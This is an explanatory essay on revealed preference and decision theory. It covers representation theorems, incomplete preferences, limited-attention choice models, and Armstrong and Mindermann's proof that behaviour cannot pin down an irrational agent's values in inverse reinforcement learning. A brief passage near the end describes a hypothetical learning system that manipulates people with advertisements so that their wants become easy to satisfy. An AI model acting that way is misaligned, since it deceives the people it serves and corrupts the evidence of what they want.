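Suppose Nora is indifferent between getting £10 if it rains tomorrow and getting £10 if it stays dry. Her friend concludes that Nora thinks rain has a probability of ½. But Nora might think it has a probability of only ¼ and value money three times as much in the rain, when she would need a taxi. Take any bet that pays r pounds if it rains and d pounds if it doesn't. Its expected utility on the first account is

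½u(r) + ½u(d)

and on the second it is

¼ × 3u(r) + ¾u(d) = ¾u(r) + ¾u(d)

The second figure is always one and a half times the first, so both accounts rank all bets on the rain in the same order. The friend could make any probability of rain between 0 and 1 fit by adjusting how much money is worth to Nora when it rains. For example, if she thinks the probability of rain is 1 in 10, money must be worth nine times as much to her when it rains as when it stays dry.

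Utility that varies in this way with what happens is called state-dependent. Savage's axioms rule out some cases, because they require Nora to rank prizes in the same order whatever the weather. Someone who prefers an umbrella to an ice cream only when it rains would break that rule. But Nora prefers more money to less in any weather, so both accounts of her satisfy it. Savage's theorem yields a single set of probabilities only if the observer also assumes that a prize has the same utility in every state. Meacham and Weisberg point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) that the standard theorems therefore can't correctly represent someone whose utilities are state-dependent. They cite a 1990 article on the problem by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane.

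It isn't always clear what the assumption requires. Suppose a pound will be worth $2 if the government wins an election and $1 if it loses. A woman is indifferent between £10 if it wins and £10 if it loses, and each extra pound is worth as much to her as the last. An observer who assumes that pounds have a constant value will infer that she gives the government a probability of ½ of winning. In dollars, the same two bets pay $20 if it wins and $10 if it loses, so an observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value will infer ⅓. To choose between these answers, the observer has to know what she plans to buy and where.

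Nora's friend can use either account to predict her bets. But suppose a reliable forecast gives rain a 50 per cent chance. If the friend thinks Nora already believes that, the friend won't bother to tell her about the forecast. If Nora actually believes the chance is 25 per cent, she may then go out without a coat.

The friend could ask Nora how likely she thinks rain is, or show Nora the forecast and see whether her bets change. If Nora already agreed with the forecast probability of ½, her bets won't change. If she thought the probability was ¼ and valued money three times as much in the rain, she will now value £10 if it rains as much as £30 if it stays dry. This test works only if Nora adopts the forecaster's figure and the forecast doesn't change how much she values money in the rain.

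### Does the utility function describe her mind?

Theorems like Savage's are called representation theorems. Buehler (1976), in *Coherent Preferences*, cautiously describes a related result for bets, saying that if the preferences are coherent, there is a probability measure from which they *could* have been inferred. This does not by itself show that Nora actually has those beliefs, or that she chooses by weighing utilities by probabilities.

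Meacham and Weisberg think the theorems give no reason to take that step. An observer can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller who never tires, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still prefers the action that keeps her safe, and takes it. The theorems still assign him his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has.

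Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem doesn't prove that a person's preferences have to fit their beliefs and desires. That is a claim about psychology, and real people's preferences don't always fit. Many who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. A fully coherent person's mind might work differently, but nobody has observed one. Meacham and Weisberg compare confident claims about such a person to claiming that a perfect utilitarian would have no bodily desires.

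The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a different problem in 2000. Instead of giving Nora's beliefs probabilities from 0 to 1, an observer can put them on a scale from 1 to 10 by using

b = 9p + 1

Suppose the strength of each of Nora's beliefs is a probability multiplied by 9, plus 1. If rain has a probability of ½, her beliefs in rain and in no rain each have a strength of 5.5. They add up to 11, but certainty is 10, so her beliefs break the rules of probability. If she chooses by a rule that first subtracts 1 from each strength and divides by 9, she will still make the same choices as someone who maximises expected utility. Her choices therefore don't show that her beliefs obey the rules of probability.

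This may be only a change of units, like measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. In the rain example, though, the accounts differ on what Nora thinks. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* similarly argues that representations which determine the same preferences are sometimes, but not always, psychologically equivalent.

An observer could avoid the problem by defining Nora's "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem gives. Meacham and Weisberg object that the number may then have little to do with what people ordinarily mean by belief. The definition also makes the advice to maximise expected utility empty, since anyone who has degrees of belief in this sense automatically follows it. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that these theorems do not show that the probabilities match a person's actual degrees of belief.

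The definition is good enough for predicting choices. But to learn why Nora chose as she did, her friend needs psychological evidence, such as what Nora says she expects, what surprises her and how she reasons.

### Preference, indifference or no ranking?

The friend has also been assuming that Nora's preferences are complete, but forced choices can't show whether they are. If Nora has to choose between Cardiff and Bangkok and picks Cardiff, she may prefer it, be indifferent, or have no ranking of the two.

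Asking again helps a little, since someone who has a clear preference and makes no mistakes will always give the same answer. But Nora could alternate between the cities because she is indifferent or because she has no ranking. Philosophers suggest distinguishing the two by making one option slightly better. Suppose the friend adds £20 to the trip to Cardiff. If Nora was indifferent between the cities, and prefers Cardiff with £20 to Cardiff without it, transitivity implies that she now prefers Cardiff with £20 to Bangkok. If she still has no preference, she wasn't indifferent. By this test, Helen has a gap in her preferences between the egg and the album, because adding a dollar to either one doesn't make her prefer it.

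One source of gaps is uncertainty about probabilities. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, describe a model by the economist Truman Bewley in which a person has several probabilities in mind and considers one option at least as good as another only if every one of them supports that ranking. Suppose Nora thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between ¼ and ½, and values every pound equally in any weather. A ticket that pays £10 if it rains is then worth between £2.50 and £5 to her:

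| Sure amount | Nora's ranking |
|---|---|
| £2 | Prefers the ticket |
| £3 | None |
| £3.20 | None |
| £6 | Prefers the money |

The extra 20p doesn't determine her choice. If she had been sure the chance of rain was 30 per cent, the ticket would have been worth exactly £3, and she would have preferred £3.20.

Forced choices can make this gap look like a cycle. Nora might take £3 instead of the ticket one day, and the ticket instead of £3.20 the next. Since she also prefers £3.20 to £3, her choices form a cycle, although she never chose against a preference.

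An observer could instead say that Nora considers one option at least as good as another if *any* of her probabilities supports that ranking. Nakamura and Yanagita also discuss this model, which comes from Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper. It makes Nora's preferences complete but not transitive, because she is indifferent between £3 and the ticket, and between the ticket and £3.20, but prefers £3.20 to £3. The observer can therefore describe the same hesitation as a failure of completeness or of transitivity. The first description seems better if Nora says she can't compare the ticket with the money, and the second if she says they are equally good.

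Failing to choose the improved option doesn't prove there is a gap. The improvement may be too small to notice, as half a spoonful of sugar is for the man with the tea, so the friend should first check that Nora would take Cardiff with £20 over Cardiff without it. Nora may also have a preference she hasn't discovered yet. If reading a guidebook to Bangkok settles the question, she may only have lacked information. A gap is more likely if she knows all she wants to know about both cities and £20 still makes no difference.

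Some students declined to rank retirement investments for Benjamin and colleagues. This is some evidence that people have gaps in their preferences, but the students may have had preferences they couldn't identify. A better test would let people answer "no ranking", then improve one of the options and see whether they still gave that answer.

An observer who finds a gap doesn't have to fill it. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) prove that a set of expected utilities can represent preferences that satisfy their weaker axioms, which don't require completeness. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* shows that if the observer also stops assuming that prizes have the same utility in every state, each member of the set is a probability function paired with its own state-dependent utility function. The friend would then have to allow for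 uncertainty about both the rain and the value of a taxi fare.

Jeffrey requires that it be possible to fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms, but this doesn't determine how to fill them. To choose a way, the friend needs either a new decision from Nora or a standard of her own.

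## What remains open when some choices are mistakes?

If Nora does make mistakes, her friend has to work out both what Nora wants and how she goes wrong from the same choices. Nora may have picked Cardiff because she wants to go there, or she may want to go somewhere else but tend to pick whichever city she heard about last.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine learns what people want by watching them. The machine looks for a reward function that would explain what a person does. This function gives a number to each action in each situation. Most methods assume that people act in their own best interests apart from random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a machine could learn without that assumption.

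### Any values fit any behaviour

They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including the person's reasoning and biases. Together they produce a policy, π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

The machine in their proof already knows the whole policy, so it has nothing more to learn by watching.

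Any reward function fits everything Nora will ever do if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces her actual behaviour. For example, a reward function that rewards her only for standing in puddles, paired with this planner, describes someone who wants to stand in puddles but is very bad at finding them. The same construction works for every policy, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

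It is natural to object that this planner isn't planning. Someone who would act the same way whatever she wanted isn't acting on her wants. But excluding such planners doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the friend has a sensible account of Nora, with a reward function R and a planner p that responds to it. Define a new planner, −p, that reverses the sign of any reward function and then does what p would do. If Nora's reward function is −R, the two reversals cancel out:

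(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

This second Nora hates everything the first one likes, but she gets those things anyway because she is systematically wrong about how to get what she wants. Her planner's choices depend on her wants just as much as the sensible planner's do.

Even without such a strange planner, opposite desires can explain the same action. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player calls her opponent Bob's bet with a strong hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the two cards.

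### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar difficulty, since many theories fit any set of data, and they often deal with it by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Three absurd pairs do very well by this measure:

| Reward function | Planner | Why it fits |
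|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Indifferent: always produces the person's actual behaviour | The planner ignores rewards |
| 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | The person's actual choice always scores highest |
| −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | The person's actual choice always scores lowest |

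The second reward function is essentially the one that made the twitching robot a perfect maximiser.

We can turn a program for any pair that fits Nora into a program for her policy by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. This means no such pair can be much simpler than her policy. The absurd pairs consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a pair that fits her can be.

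Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person is much more complicated. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for wine, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate. They offer this as a conjecture with informal support, but the argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on it. Reversing a sensible account adds only two minus signs, so we can't distinguish Nora from her opposite by preferring the simpler account.

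The length of a program depends on the programming language, and for some languages the result is false. But to design a language in which the character "0" stands for the true account of Nora and every other account takes millions of characters, someone would need to know the true account first. The proofs require only that a language can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, in short programs. Simplicity still doesn't identify the true account if we count running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one can divide an absurd explanation between them.

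### How bad could a wrong guess be?

A machine that acts on the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm by regret, the difference between the best total reward possible and the total the machine achieves. They cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

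To see why, take any reward function R. Let H be the highest possible total reward under R, L the lowest, and V the total the machine earns. If R is the true reward function, the machine's regret is H − V. If the true reward function is −R, the best possible total is −L and the machine earns −V, so its regret is V − L. The two regrets add up to H − L, so at least one of them is at least half of H − L. For the reward function with the largest gap between H and L, that gap is the worst regret possible.

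Suppose Cardiff is worth 1 to Nora, Bangkok 0 and Amsterdam −1, or the reverse. If her friend books Cardiff, the regret could be 2. If her friend books Bangkok, the regret is 1 either way. The bound is for the worst case over all reward functions. A friend with good reason to think Nora likes Cardiff can expect to do much better, but that reason must come from something other than Nora's behaviour.

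### Coherence doesn't choose between opposites

Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss the coherence axioms, but requiring coherent values doesn't rule out any of the candidate reward functions in their theorem. Like a utility function, a reward function always gives a complete and transitive ranking. If R ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, −R ranks them in the opposite order, which is also transitive. If someone ranks lotteries by expected utility, the reverse ranking also satisfies independence and continuity. Even a reward of zero for everything gives a transitive ranking, in which everything is tied.

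The axioms do exclude something when an observer applies them to choices, but she has then already assumed that people mostly choose what they prefer, which is an assumption about the planner. Nora's three answers are compatible with all six rankings of the cities if we allow enough mistakes. Three of the rankings require one mistake each, and their opposites require two each. If Nora had given 45 consistent answers about ten cities, her apparent ranking would require no mistakes and its opposite would require 45. Nearly everyone would accept the apparent ranking, because they think people usually pick what they like.

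Armstrong and Mindermann call a belief of this kind a normative assumption. It concerns which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't establish it. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. The theorem can therefore be true even if we are usually right about one another.

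### Did she prefer it, or miss the alternative?

Economists faced a similar problem when they allowed for limited attention. If Nora picks Bangkok when Amsterdam is also available, she may prefer Bangkok, or she may not have noticed Amsterdam. Someone using a search engine may pick the best result on the first page and never see a better one on the second.

Without some restriction on what people notice, their choices reveal nothing about their preferences. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) give a short proof in *Revealed Attentional Interference*. If a person noticed only the option she chose each time, her choices fit every possible ranking, just as they would under the planner that ignores rewards.

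Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, propose the mild restriction that removing an option someone doesn't notice doesn't change what else she notices. Suppose Nora makes her usual three choices between pairs, picks Cardiff when she sees all three cities, and switches to Amsterdam when Bangkok sells out. She must have noticed Bangkok, because otherwise its removal would have made no difference. She still picked Cardiff, so she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok.

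Her favourite city is still uncertain. She may prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but overlook Cardiff when Amsterdam is the only alternative. Or she may prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff and Cardiff to Bangkok, but overlook Amsterdam whenever Bangkok is available.

Another plausible restriction is that a person who notices an option on a long menu also notices it on a shorter one. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) lists every combination of ranking and attention that fits these four choices, with eleven under the first restriction and six under the second. The first list includes the ranking Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam, and the second includes the reverse ranking.

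The only combination on both lists is that Nora likes Amsterdam best and overlooks it whenever Bangkok is on offer. If the friend were confident of both restrictions, she should book Amsterdam, even though Nora picked Cardiff when all three cities were available.

### A cautious rule

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid guessing what goes on in people's minds. Under their rule, an observer ranks X above Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available.

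For Nora's four choices, the rule ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. It doesn't rank Cardiff and Amsterdam against each other, because she has chosen each when the other was available. So the ranking isn't transitive, but it can't contain a cycle as long as the observer knows what the person would choose from every finite menu. If some options formed a cycle, the person would still choose one of them from a menu of just those options. But another option on that menu would rank above the chosen one, and the rule allows that only if the person never chooses the lower option when the higher one is available.

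The rule also never treats a choice as a mistake if the observer has decided to count it. If someone's choices are very close to those of a person with an ordinary utility function, the rule gives nearly the same results as standard economics, so small inconsistencies don't ruin the method.

But Bernheim and Rangel's rule can still get a preference backwards if people overlook options. In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, with product names added, a supermarket customer visits only the first aisle. She likes granola best, then porridge, cornflakes and muesli. The first aisle has room for two products, and the manager always puts muesli and cornflakes there when they are in stock. Porridge and muesli come in boxes too big to share an aisle. The customer therefore never buys porridge when the shop has muesli, though she does buy muesli when those are the only two products. The rule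 ranks muesli above porridge, but she prefers porridge.

The restriction on attention gives the right answer. When the shop has everything, she buys cornflakes. When muesli sells out, the manager moves porridge into the first aisle and she buys porridge, so she must have noticed the muesli and preferred cornflakes to it. When cornflakes sell out too, granola takes their place and she switches from porridge to granola, so she prefers porridge to cornflakes. Transitivity then implies that she prefers porridge to muesli. The axiom recovers a preference that no direct choice shows, but only if we also make an assumption about attention.

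Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices people make when they misunderstand their options, so their rule would also avoid the error if the observer knew about the aisles. They define a mistake as a choice made in suspect conditions that conflicts with choices made in better ones. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into traffic that comes from the right. The visitors don't want to be run over, and they choose differently when they notice the traffic.

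Coherence can't determine which choices to exclude. Suppose Joe orders fruit when he chooses lunch a day ahead but takes cake when he chooses at the counter. The choices he makes in advance may be consistent with one another, and so may the ones he makes at the counter. Any single choice is also consistent by itself. Asking Joe in advance which choices to respect doesn't settle the matter either, because his answer is another choice made in advance.

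### How much can better models recover?

Economists have proposed many models in which people first narrow down their options and then choose the best of those left. In *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2024) applied such models to experimental data with 45 possible comparisons between options. Assuming people considered every option, their choices revealed an average of 28 preferences. Under the most informative of the established two-stage models, they revealed only one. The larger figure depends on people having considered everything, so it isn't necessarily more accurate.

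Akgün and Gerasimou found a similar problem in an experiment in which 277 people, recruited from a website for knitters, chose from every menu that could be made from four knitted dresses. The choices of 195 people fitted a single ranking. Masatlioglu and colleagues' model could perfectly explain the choices of 75 of the other 82, but in an average of 1,932 ways each. Keeping only the explanations in which people noticed as much as possible for a given ranking reduced that average to about eight. When Akgün and Gerasimou instead assumed full attention and allowed a few slips, they usually found a single best ranking.

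In a second experiment, with five ponchos and fewer of the possible menus, the attention model fitted every participant's choices. It also fitted the random choices of all 10,000 simulated people, so its perfect fit was no evidence that it was true.

Some recent models do identify preferences uniquely. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* models a person who deliberates with some probability and picks the best option, and otherwise picks on impulse, with a fixed weight for each option. Suppose Joe chooses fruit over cake 55 per cent of the time. He may prefer fruit on reflection, deliberate 40 per cent of the time and otherwise pick fruit 25 per cent of the time. Or he may prefer cake on reflection, deliberate 20 per cent of the time and otherwise pick fruit about 69 per cent of the time. Adding other snacks to the menu separates the two explanations, because the ratio of fruit to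 cake among his impulsive choices must stay the same. The paper proves that choices from menus of two and three options are enough to recover everything in the model.

This is an advance on having thousands of explanations, but it depends on the formula being right. According to the paper, the same formula also describes someone who sometimes follows a ranking that another person recommends. The data would then uniquely identify the recommended ranking, which might not be what the chooser wants.

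Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, also obtain unique preferences, in two models of people who pay limited attention to features such as price or size. Cheung and colleagues estimate only how much advertisements or recommendations affect what people consider. If a shop often displays a product that a customer would buy if she considered it, but she rarely buys it, the display can't often have made her consider it. This puts an upper limit on the display's influence. They need a further assumption about how attention works without the display to get a lower limit.

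### What happens when the assumptions are wrong?

A wrong assumption about mistakes can make an observer confidently wrong about what someone wants. Suppose Joe prefers fruit to cake but takes whichever the cafeteria displays more prominently, which is cake on eight days out of ten. An observer who doesn't know about the display assumes that Joe takes the snack he prefers 80 per cent of the time and slips at random otherwise. If she starts out undecided, after ten days she will put the odds that he prefers cake at 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1. After a hundred days with the same proportions, the odds will be 4⁶⁰ to 1, so more data makes her more certain of the wrong answer. If she knew about the display, she would realise that she couldn't infer his preference from these choices.

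Researchers can check for this kind of error in an experiment by giving participants preferences, for instance by paying them according to a known formula. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) set the value of each feature of the options. Participants reacted much more to some features than others because their attention was uneven, which substantially biased the preferences that standard methods inferred. Telling participants the value of a desirable feature made them attend to it much more, even when they already knew the value, so an economist would be wrong to take their reaction as a sign of how much they cared about the feature.

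Sometimes two explanations fit the data equally well and disagree about how much harm a policy does. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, compares people who differ in what they want with people who all want the same thing but ignore anything above a certain price, which differs from person to person. Suppose 60 people out of 100 buy a lamp at £10, 30 buy it at £20 and nobody buys it at £30. Then the price rises from £10 to £20:

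| Explanation | Loss to each of the 30 who still buy | Loss to each of the 30 who stop |
|---|---|---|
| People value the lamp differently | £10 | At most £10 |
| Everyone values it at £30, but some ignore it at £20 | £10 | £20 |

On the first explanation, people who stop buying the lamp didn't think it was worth more than £20. On the second, they missed a lamp that was worth £30 to them and had cost them £10. Patel proves that the attention model can reproduce any data from a common type of model with varying preferences, and that it implies losses at least as large. People probably differ in both ways.

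A machine can also change the behaviour it is learning from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from the resulting purchases that they really like the product. Even if a system estimates only a 1 per cent chance that people truly want whatever it persuades them to want, it may calculate that its best plan is to persuade them to want something extremely easy to supply.

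### Which assumptions could break the tie?

An observer who knows exactly how someone errs can work backwards from their choices to what they want. Owain Evans and colleagues built a program that did this for agents who neglected the future or had false beliefs. But the observer needs to know how strong a bias is in each person and situation, not just that it exists. She must also be right that it is a bias, since someone who spends all his money today may lack self-control, or he may care little about his old age.

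Asking people what they want is often the easiest solution. If Nora says she didn't see Amsterdam on the list, her friend can stop treating her earlier choice as a preference. But speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. The Nora who wants the opposite of everything she chooses would also say the opposite of what she wants. Her friend has to assume that she is usually sincere and knows her own mind. That is reasonable for holidays, but less so for things people are ashamed of or have never thought about.

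Bernheim and Rangel suggest relying on people's agreement that some conditions are bad for making decisions. An observer could provisionally exclude choices made under those conditions and check whether her conclusions change when she includes them. Any dispute could then depend on evidence about what the person noticed or understood, such as an eye test for someone who misread a label. Agreement is weaker evidence about what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour, as well as the disagreement in Slovic and Tversky's experiment on the Allais paradox.

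Response times can help distinguish a preference from a slip, but they are less useful for detecting mistakes that people make quickly. If Nora sees only Bangkok, she may pick it at once, and an observer would take her speed as a sign of a strong preference. Response times also can't rule out the reversed Nora unless we assume that fast answers tend to be right. Without that assumption, she might choose fastest when one city is much worse than the other, and choose the worse one.

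An observer might instead look at how a person decides. If the poker player were a computer program, we could read its code and see whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this works only if the parts of the code do what their names suggest. For a human player, we would have to work out what the brain activity represents, which is much harder than reading a variable's name.

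The most direct way to reject the reversed Nora is to assume something about what people value. She would have to want hunger, injury and loneliness, and spend her life avoiding them by mistake. We can dismiss this because we know from our own lives that people generally dislike these things. That is a substantive judgement, and an observer who relied on it too freely might dismiss unusual desires that someone really has. But it is much safer to assume that people rarely want to starve than that they rarely want to visit Amsterdam. The safer assumption rules out the reversed Nora but doesn't help her friend decide which of the three cities to book.
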